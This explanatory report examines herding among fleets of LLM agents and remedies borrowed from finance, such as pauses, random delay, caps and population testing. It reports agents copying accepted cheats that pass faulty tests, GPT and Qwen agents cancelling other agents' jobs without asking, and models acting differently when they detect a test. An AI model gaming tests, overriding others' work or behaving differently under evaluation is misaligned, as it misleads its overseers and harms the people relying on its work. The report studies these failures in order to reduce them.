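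Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because it shows them how to pass a test that they could not pass honestly. Vaid found support for both explanations. When a line in the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96 to 68 percent. This drop suggests that permission mattered, but most agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and a third of the agents that saw them cheated anyway.

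Some agents cheated without seeing an example. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents in teams that got neither that sentence nor any earlier work to look at cheated in only 4 of 68. The sentence acted as a common signal, so an owner who saw a whole team cheating might wrongly conclude that the agents had learned it from one another.

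Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, 11 percent of the others cheated in the next round and 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

That last comparison probably overstates the effect of neighbours, because some problems may prompt more cheating than others, and cheating would cluster on those problems even if agents didn't copy each other. Seeing honest agents fail also encouraged cheating. In a separate test, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, while none cheated after seeing an empty file.

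A warning from an honest agent often stopped the spread. In a test without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater among six teammates. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Similarly, a little public information can break the cascades described in economic theory. Warnings were much less effective after the automatic check had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20 percent after the same warning about an unlabelled one.

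Most of the cheating ended with the conversation in which it began. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test. Real fleets will encounter such faults less often, but they may share records for much longer than a few rounds.

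### Separate agents for separate people

When each person has their own agent, sharing a resource can go badly even if nobody cheats. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single agent that served everybody, using 77 scenarios in four settings.

In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running AI models overnight, and the budget was too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers wanted to add their changes to a shared project before a deadline. In the third, a clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving somebody else's appointment. In the fourth, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips.

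The table shows the results for two Claude models in the first three settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The agents in these teams could message one another.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Shared project | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

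In the group-booking setting, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams. Without messages, the teams sharing a budget achieved 7 percent of the best outcome with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

Large teams sharing the budget often failed by doing nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66 percent in teams of 4 to 10 percent in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82 to 25 percent. An agent may have good reason to hold back when a budget is tight, as a trader did in withdrawing in May 2010, but some agent still has to run the most valuable jobs. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

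Messaging did not reliably help. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the final order had usually been sent the relevant request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached it when it ordered. At the clinic, Opus 5's teams succeeded 81 percent of the time without messaging and 70 percent with it. The teams without messaging could still share information through patients' notes.

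The clinic also provides the clearest example of a shared habit. When Sonnet 5's agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, most offered an alternative such as a waiting list or self-care advice. Opus 5's agents more often booked the patient on a later day. The agents didn't need to see one another do this, because those running the same model had the same default.

Most of what Paliskara and colleagues found is not herding, however. The single agent used the same model as the team, so its advantage came from seeing every request in one place. The experiment is good evidence that separate agents can waste a shared resource, but it does not test whether mixing models would help. Between 4 and 7 times per run, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without asking, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results, though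 the owners of the cancelled jobs might well have objected.

### How these settings differ from markets

When a crowd sells and the price falls, a trader can profit by buying and waiting for it to recover. Avoiding the crowd can also help on roads and servers, because the emptier one is faster. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested whether AI agents would choose the emptier road. Fifty copies of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two identical roads each day. A trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and up to 100 if they all used the same road.

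When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would see the message and switch to that road. About 96 percent of the agents chose the other road instead, and trips took 95 minutes. A single agent that switched roads would have saved 69 minutes, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds.

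Groups of people, by contrast, stayed close to an even split, and in mixed groups people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's trips averaged 44. The people benefited from the agents' mistake and also eased the crowding, as bargain hunters do in a market. A fleet is therefore less dangerous when it shares a resource with others who decide differently and have an alternative.

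In this respect, herding is riskier outside markets, because shared records often offer no reward for correcting the crowd. In Vaid's experiments, honest code failed the faulty test, so agents gained nothing by resisting the crowd. With an invented package name, the person best placed to profit is an attacker, who makes the mistake more harmful instead of correcting it.

In other ways, the comparison with markets overstates the danger. No lender forces an agent to send more requests after a bad day, so the forced selling of 2007 has no close equivalent. Deadlines can create similar pressure, but they often leave time to spare. In the two-server experiment, crowding onto one server did no harm when the agents had a second round to finish. Most servers also have an owner who can intervene. An exchange can pause trading but cannot supply buyers, whereas Cloudflare could limit requests, add capacity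 and reverse a faulty update.

The owner has to notice the problem first, which may be difficult without a public price. Everyone could see the E-mini falling in 2010, but a thousand agents installing the same wrong package would look like a thousand ordinary downloads. The harm could stay hidden for a long time, as it did with rents. Publishing more information would not always help, since the public request counts made the 16 agents switch servers together.

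Text can also influence LLM agents, whereas it had no effect on the selling program of 2010. In the road experiment, a one-sentence warning added half an hour to the average trip. This makes the risk worse, because one mistaken or malicious message can affect agents with many different owners. The effect varied by model, though. The warning also pushed Claude Haiku and Gemini agents away from the recommended road, but they did not lock onto the other one.

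Good instructions can spread just as easily. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent at the clinic to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from any caller and to book before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5's teams rose from 71 to 95 percent, higher than the single agent's rate without those instructions. A fleet with one owner may therefore be easier to correct than a market, where hundreds of firms would each have to change their programs.

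Finally, the effects of some actions do not reverse on their own. Share prices recovered within days in 2007 and within minutes in 2010, and the exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades. AWS traces its October 2025 failure to two copies of a program that updated the internet addresses of its database service. One copy had fallen behind and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other copy was clearing out outdated lists and deleted this one while it was in use. This removed every address for the service in that region. The program could not restore them, so engineers had to do it by hand, which took more than two and a half hours.

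The example shows why waiting for recovery can be useless outside markets, although it involved two programs with conflicting timing rather than a herd. The lost addresses could at least be replaced. If a fleet deletes files that have no backup or publishes a customer's private data, the damage may be permanent. Code repositories are safer in this respect because they normally keep earlier versions.

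## Pauses, staggering and diversity as remedies

After the crash of 1987, US exchanges agreed to stop all stock trading if prices fell far enough in one day. That rule had no effect in May 2010, because the first halt required a 10 percent fall in the Dow and the index fell at most a little over 9 percent. Regulators have since lowered the threshold and added limits on single shares and on brokers. Each of these rules has a possible counterpart for LLM agents.

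### Halting the whole market

The current US circuit breakers compare the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. If the index falls 7 percent before 3:25 p.m., all US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall before that time triggers a second 15-minute halt, and a 20 percent fall at any time ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 5,000 on Monday, Tuesday's halts would come at 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

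These levels first stopped the market in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

| March 2020 | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 | Seconds after the 9:30 opening | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index did not reach the 13 percent level on any of these days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rule. On 12 and 16 March, prices still ended the day well below the level at which trading had stopped. A fifteen-minute halt gives people time to check for errors and find buyers, but prices in March 2020 were falling in response to real bad news.

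China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

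Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it. Suppose the index is down 4 percent, the halt comes at 5 percent, and an investor needs cash today. She sells at once, which moves the index closer to the limit and gives the next investor the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. It raises the feedback gain g as the price approaches the limit.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile, and so more likely to reach the limit that triggers a halt. Buyers may also leave early. Firms that supply liquidity may withdraw before a halt they expect, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an MIT Sloan article.

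China's two limits were only 2 percentage points apart, so after the first halt a small further fall was enough to close the market until the next day. The first two US levels are 6 points apart, which may be why nothing similar happened in 2020. But the Chinese case is not a clean test of the magnet effect, because investors that week also had bad news about manufacturing and the currency, and they expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire.

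### Limits on single shares and single brokers

Since 2013, US exchanges have also set a moving price band for each share. For most large companies, the band extends 5 percent above and below the average price of the past five minutes. A share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If sellers offer it at $38 and buyers do not accept those offers within 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes and then restarts with an auction. Under this rule, Accenture's share price could not have dropped from about $40 to one cent within minutes, as it did in May 2010.

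The bands worked less well when many shares hit them together. On the morning of 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Many were funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held had stopped trading. Some funds then fell much further than the shares they held. A pause that protects one share can therefore remove information that traders need elsewhere, as a pause seems to have done when the pound fell in 2016.

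The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires a broker that connects trading programs to an exchange to check every order automatically before it reaches the market. The broker must block any order that exceeds a preset limit on the client's credit or the broker's own capital, or that shows signs of error, such as an absurd price or duplication of an earlier order.

This rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had not linked its capital limit to the system that sent the orders.

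Even a perfect check of this kind covers one firm at a time. The funds of August 2007 might all have passed, because none needed to place an order it could not afford. The danger came from their combined sales, which no broker could see.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli tested remedies aimed at combined sales in a simulation where AI agents manage money for thousands of clients, who together own 5 percent of a market of 20 large US companies. Apart from the agents' influence, share prices follow real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks.

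Each day, every agent forms a view of each share. If its client starts a conversation, which is more likely after a large market move, the agent adjusts the client's mix of shares. An automatic risk check then runs for every client, including those who did not talk to their agent. Half the agents follow a volatility rule and sell when recent price swings exceed a limit. Thirty percent follow a loss rule and halve a client's holdings once the client is down more than 15 percent from their peak. These trades move prices, and the next day's checks use the new prices.

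Kohli estimates that the clients' views vary like those of about 2.0 independent decision-makers. One company had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. If clients are spread across providers in the same way, two randomly chosen clients have a 66 percent chance of sharing a provider. Kohli assumes that the views of clients who share a provider have a correlation of 0.6, with personal circumstances accounting for the differences. The correlation is about 0.29 for clients of different providers. The average correlation is therefore 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.29, or about 0.49, and the effective number of independent decision-makers cannot exceed 1/0.49, or about 2.0. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise that limit only to 3.5.

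Yet these shared views did not cause market-wide selling. Kohli measured extreme selling by how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down over five days, taking the fall that only 1 percent of five-day periods exceeded. That fall was no larger when everyone used one provider than when all views were independent. An agent that likes one share usually sells others to buy it, so shared views moved individual shares but largely cancelled out across the market. The risk rules, by contrast, made many clients sell all kinds of shares at the same time.

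Kohli concludes that provider concentration drives crowding in single shares, while automatic rules drive market-wide selling. The simulation supports the claim about automatic rules better than the claim about concentration. Stronger views raised extreme moves in single shares from 3.9 to 4.85 percent, but replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones had no detectable effect on those moves. The replacement reduced a narrower measure of crowding by about 5 percent, and only when views were strong.

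Concentration mattered much more when one provider failed. Kohli gave one provider's agents a false, pessimistic reading of the market for five days. Prices fell by 1.05 percent when that provider served 80 percent of clients, but by 0.19 percent when it was one of ten. When every provider received the same false reading, prices fell by about 1.2 percent however the clients were divided. Having ten providers also means that more of them can fail, so diversity makes the worst failure smaller but does not necessarily reduce the total damage over many years.

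The table shows how each remedy changed extreme selling.

| Change to the agents | Extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No detectable change |
| Much more personalised views | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Participation limit | −35% |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

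The participation limit takes effect when the agents' combined trading reaches 20 percent of a normal day's volume, and caps that trading at 10 percent. Used alone, the limit restricted trading on about one day in seven. With the other two remedies, it was needed on fewer than one day in a hundred, because the agents rarely sold together. The combination had no measurable cost for clients. Random noise in the agents' views made them trade back and forth so much that it cost clients up to 2.26 percent a year.

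The best remedy depended on the rule. When every agent used the volatility rule, varied settings cut extreme selling by 65 percent, and slower trading cut it by 19 percent. When every agent used the loss rule, slower trading cut extreme selling by 34 percent, and varied settings had no detectable effect. The clients already had different mixes of shares and cash, so they reached their loss limits at different times.

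Kohli also replayed real crashes with AI advisers managing 10 percent of the market. The 2020 crash became 8.6 percentage points deeper without the combined remedy and about 2.5 points deeper with it. The 2008 crash became slightly shallower, because the agents sold early and had begun buying again before the market reached its lowest point.

### Assumptions behind the 63 percent

These results come from one author's model, which uses formulas rather than language models as agents. A real LLM agent might persuade a frightened client to stay invested, or it might alarm a client who was calm. The results can't yet be checked because there are no data on the combined trades of such agents.

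The starting point makes varied settings look especially useful because the market is highly synchronised to begin with. Kohli sets each client's volatility limit in proportion to the share of their money in stocks, so a cautious client with 30 percent in stocks and a bold one with 90 percent reach their limits at roughly the same level of market volatility. If real advisers already use different limits, varying them further would achieve less.

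The weak effect of shared views is also partly a result of the study's design. Agents make small adjustments around a fixed long-term share of stocks, so their ordinary views can hardly lead them to sell everything. If all users of a popular model were advised to move into cash, that advice would directly cause market-wide selling. The test with false information is closer to that case, and in that test the provider's size had a large effect.

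Other investors appear only in the formula that turns agents' trades into price changes. Nobody in the model buys bargains or sells ahead of the agents, the way some firms sold ahead of portfolio insurers in October 1987. Spreading a sale over five days would give such firms four more days to sell first, so staged execution could work less well in a real market.

The formula also makes each additional sale move the price less than the one before, which keeps the feedback gain g low. When Kohli made price changes proportional to sales and gave every agent risk rules, extreme falls grew from about 3 percent to more than 10 percent as the agents' share of the market rose from 5 to 20 percent. The reduction from the combined remedy stayed between 59 and 70 percent under 14 alternative assumptions, though all of these kept the same basic design.

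### Two reasons more providers may not help

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* also concludes that buying models from more providers would do little, because models from different companies respond alike. In Kohli's model, by contrast, the risk rules caused the market-wide selling, so even fully independent views would not have reduced it.

Kohli takes the correlation between providers from the earlier study, so the two are not independent evidence. The earlier study's market had a single asset, so a shared view necessarily moved the whole market, whereas Kohli's agents could switch between 20 shares. Shared judgement can matter as much on a server or a code repository as it did in the single-asset market, because there may be no opposite action to cancel its effect.

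Despite both results, there is still a good case for keeping a second provider in reserve. Mixing models limits how many agents one faulty update or one compromised company can affect, but it requires testing and maintaining several models, some of them weaker than the best. Giving agents different limits and waiting times takes much less work, and a fleet's owner can do it without changing the model.

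### What financial regulators are considering

The Bank of England has moved from watching AI traders to simulating them. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank became concerned, it would talk first to the firms involved and then to regulators. By April 2026 it was planning tests of herding that could make market selloffs worse, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

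Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked in a speech on 30 June whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse (*Agents of change*, Breeden, 2026). She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which design choices lead agents to herd. Breeden presented the remedies as questions for that work, and noted that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

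An agent with a public goal might, for instance, sell more slowly in a crisis. If only one firm's agent did this, that firm would lose money to the others, so a regulator would probably have to require it of every firm. But giving every agent the same instruction can create a new herd. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, a warning about crowding led nearly all the agents to take the other road.

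Hall's tone had changed by November 2026, when he warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, he had proposed testing trading agents together in simulated markets and holding them to closely monitored risk and stop-loss limits. The tests could reveal herding before it reaches a real market. The limits would protect each firm, but if every firm chose similar ones, they would make firms sell together, like the risk rules in Kohli's model.

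The committee's assessment that month also considered many agents responding to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) doubts that an emergency stop would be enough. He considers an extreme case in which AI traders can predict people but people can't predict them. Such traders might trigger a halt on purpose to shut out rivals, or take positions before the auction that follows it. Switching off all AI trading could be worse, because firms would lose half-completed hedges and most of the market's liquidity at once. He calls this the "kill switch illusion".

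Brunnermeier would instead divide the market in advance into one venue for slow, simple orders from people and another for fast orders from AI traders. If the fast venue failed, essential trading could move to the slow one. The split would reduce liquidity somewhat on ordinary days, and the slow venue would need enough business to keep its traders in practice.

Arbitrage could also undo the separation. In 1987 and 2010, arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures to shares. Blocking them would protect the slow venue but cut the fast venue off from buyers. A cutoff like that may be why the last minute of the 2010 crash was so steep.

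Brunnermeier suggests making collusion harder by matching orders in batches at random times, publishing less detailed market data, and requiring firms to use different kinds of trading system. Slower, less detailed information would make it harder for an AI trader to detect and punish a rival that stopped colluding. The proposal to require different systems concerns differences in how programs learn, so Kohli's result about providers is not evidence against it.

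He also wants central banks to test what would happen if a widely used model failed or its maker withdrew it. In Brunnermeier's slides, the withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 is an example of dependence on such a model. Banks would need to show that they could switch to another model. The test should cover all banks together, since a backup that can serve one bank may fail if fifty switch to it at once.

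### A fleet-wide pause

Who can apply a remedy to LLM agents depends on who controls them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between fleets that one organisation runs, shared platforms whose members agree on rules, and open environments such as the public internet, where no one has authority over every agent. An owner can do less alone as its agents move further from its own systems.

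An owner can pause its own fleet. A model provider can stop every agent that uses its model, whoever owns the agent, and a server operator can refuse requests from all of them. A government could order any of these companies to act, but agents running on freely downloadable models would be much harder to reach.

A market circuit breaker is tied to an index, but the owner of a fleet of AI agents must choose what triggers a pause. The trigger could be a sudden rise in deletions, failed requests or identical actions, though this would miss slow damage, such as rents set $25 too high. A trigger that is too sensitive will stop useful work, and an attacker could set it off deliberately.

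The pause can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through a database change may leave the data unusable or lock others out of a file they need. A safer design lets each agent finish or undo its current step before stopping, though stopping then takes longer. Agents doing essential work, such as monitoring patients, need a fallback that does not depend on the same model.

Restarting is even riskier. Suppose a fleet normally sends 400 requests a second to a server that can handle 500, and work keeps arriving during a ten-minute pause. When the pause ends, 240,000 requests are waiting. The server can handle only 100 extra requests a second, so it needs 40 minutes to catch up even if the requests return in perfect order. If all the agents restart together, they may overload it again, as Cloudflare's dashboards did. Markets use a reopening auction to deal with this problem. A fleet could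 instead restart in small groups, with each group starting only after the previous one is working normally.

Agents might have their own magnet effect. If they can see a pause is close, those with deadlines may rush to finish, and the rush could trigger the pause. Hiding the trigger would reduce this risk but make it harder for other people to plan around a pause.

### Random delay

Random delay is the easiest remedy to apply, and an owner can add it without anyone's permission. It prevents retry storms by spreading requests over time. Each task takes slightly longer, which matters little unless the task is urgent, such as an emergency call.

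Agents can also decide at random whether to act. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), which studies agents competing for limited capacity, recommends that each agent act with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With 10,000 agents and room for 500, each would try 5 percent of the time. Attempts would average 500 per round but slightly exceed capacity in nearly half of all rounds. Lowering the probability to 4.5 percent would leave a tenth of the capacity unused on average but cut overloads to less than one round in a hundred.

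The same paper advises using the language model to set the policy and ordinary code to make the random choice. This is sensible because copies of a model that each pick a "random" waiting time may well pick the same one. The paper also found that larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 percent, but the conditions for the two groups did not fully match.

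Kohli's results suggest randomising when agents act rather than what they believe. Noise in the agents' views made their decisions worse without reducing extreme selling, while slower trades helped. Delay does not correct a shared mistake, but it may give people time to notice one. If a thousand agents have decided to order the wrong part and the orders are spread over a day, someone may catch the error after the first fifty.

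Agents that refuse to wait could also get served first, so owners have a reason to cheat. A server can prevent this by giving each agent it turns away a different time to return and ignoring that agent until then.

### Caps on simultaneous action

A cap limits how many agents can do something at once, or how much they can do together. The owner of a code repository could allow ten changes an hour, and a cloud company could limit the total number of requests from one customer. Anything over the cap has to wait in a queue, which may delay urgent repairs along with everything else.

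Like the Market Access Rule, a cap on each owner can fail to limit the total load. If a hundred companies each stay below a limit of 50 requests a second, a server that handles 500 may still receive nearly 5,000. The server's owner is therefore better placed to set the limit than any fleet's owner. Agents could respond by reserving places early or splitting one large action into many small ones, so the cap should apply to the effect of actions as well as the number of requests.

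For destructive actions, the number of agents with permission matters more than their speed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) considers coding agents that all use one model. To limit the damage from an update that impairs the model's judgement, it proposes removing the dangerous permission or dividing it among separate groups. If only 20 of 1,000 agents can delete files, the other 980 can't, however bad the update is. But those 20 need close protection, because an attacker who controls them can still delete everything within their reach.

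Model providers could also release each update to a small share of agents first. This works well when mistakes show up quickly, but a flaw that appears only in a rare crisis could pass through every stage and reach the whole fleet.

### Limits on shared data

Owners can give agents different documents, hide other agents' choices or delay information about a shared resource. In Song's experiment, agents with no documents in common acted much less alike. In the two-server experiment, jobs finished sooner when agents could not see the request counts. Platforms could use the same measures on agents they do not own. The RealPage settlement is a legal precedent for limiting shared data, though its purpose was to protect competition.

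The harm in hiding information from agents depends on whether the information is true and useful. Hiding a storm warning from half of the delivery agents would vary their routes, but only by sending some trucks towards a closed road. In Vaid's experiments, hiding the shared record would have stopped agents from copying accepted cheats, but it would also have hidden the warnings from honest agents. It seems better to share facts and safety warnings with everyone while limiting how much agents see of one another's unreviewed choices.

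Separate documents may also come from the same source. Ten news sites can carry the same wire story, and a false report carried by all of them will reach every agent. An owner who counts documents without tracing their sources could easily overestimate the protection they give.

### Testing a population of agents

Tests of single agents miss joint failures, so *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* calls for audits of correlation across whole populations of agents. Advisor Perspectives (2026) proposes simulating markets and disclosing agents' objectives and trading limits. A model provider could run such tests across many owners' agents, and a regulator could require them. The tests would mainly require computing time and access to private records.

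Kohli shows how to measure correlation without collecting those records in one place. Each agent's trades are first put on a common scale with a variance of 1. Every platform then adds up its own agents' trades, and an encrypted calculation combines the sums so that the regulator sees only the total, with noise added to protect individual clients. For 1,000 agents, the average square of that total is 1,000 if they trade independently and a million if they trade identically. If it is 200,800, the effective number of agents is 1,000² ÷ 200,800, or about 5. For 100,000 clients, the noise changed the typical estimate by only 0.2 percent.

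A low correlation between agents' trades would not prove that a market is safe. Kohli tried to forecast extreme selling in 240 simulated markets with different settings. The correlation explained only 1 percent of the variation between markets, while an index based on the size of the agents' combined trades, the market's volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56 percent. The correlation leaves out how much the agents trade, so two tiny, identical agents would look more alarming than a huge, partly correlated fleet.

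For other fleets, the equivalent would be to compare the agents' combined demand with what the server, clinic or repository can handle. Measurements from calm days would still miss agents that behave differently until a rare event makes them all act alike. A better test would put many copies through the same simulated emergency, such as a server failure or a false news report, and let each copy's actions affect the others. But Brunnermeier points out that some models behave differently when they detect a test, so owners would need to compare the results with records from real incidents, including small ones that caused no damage.
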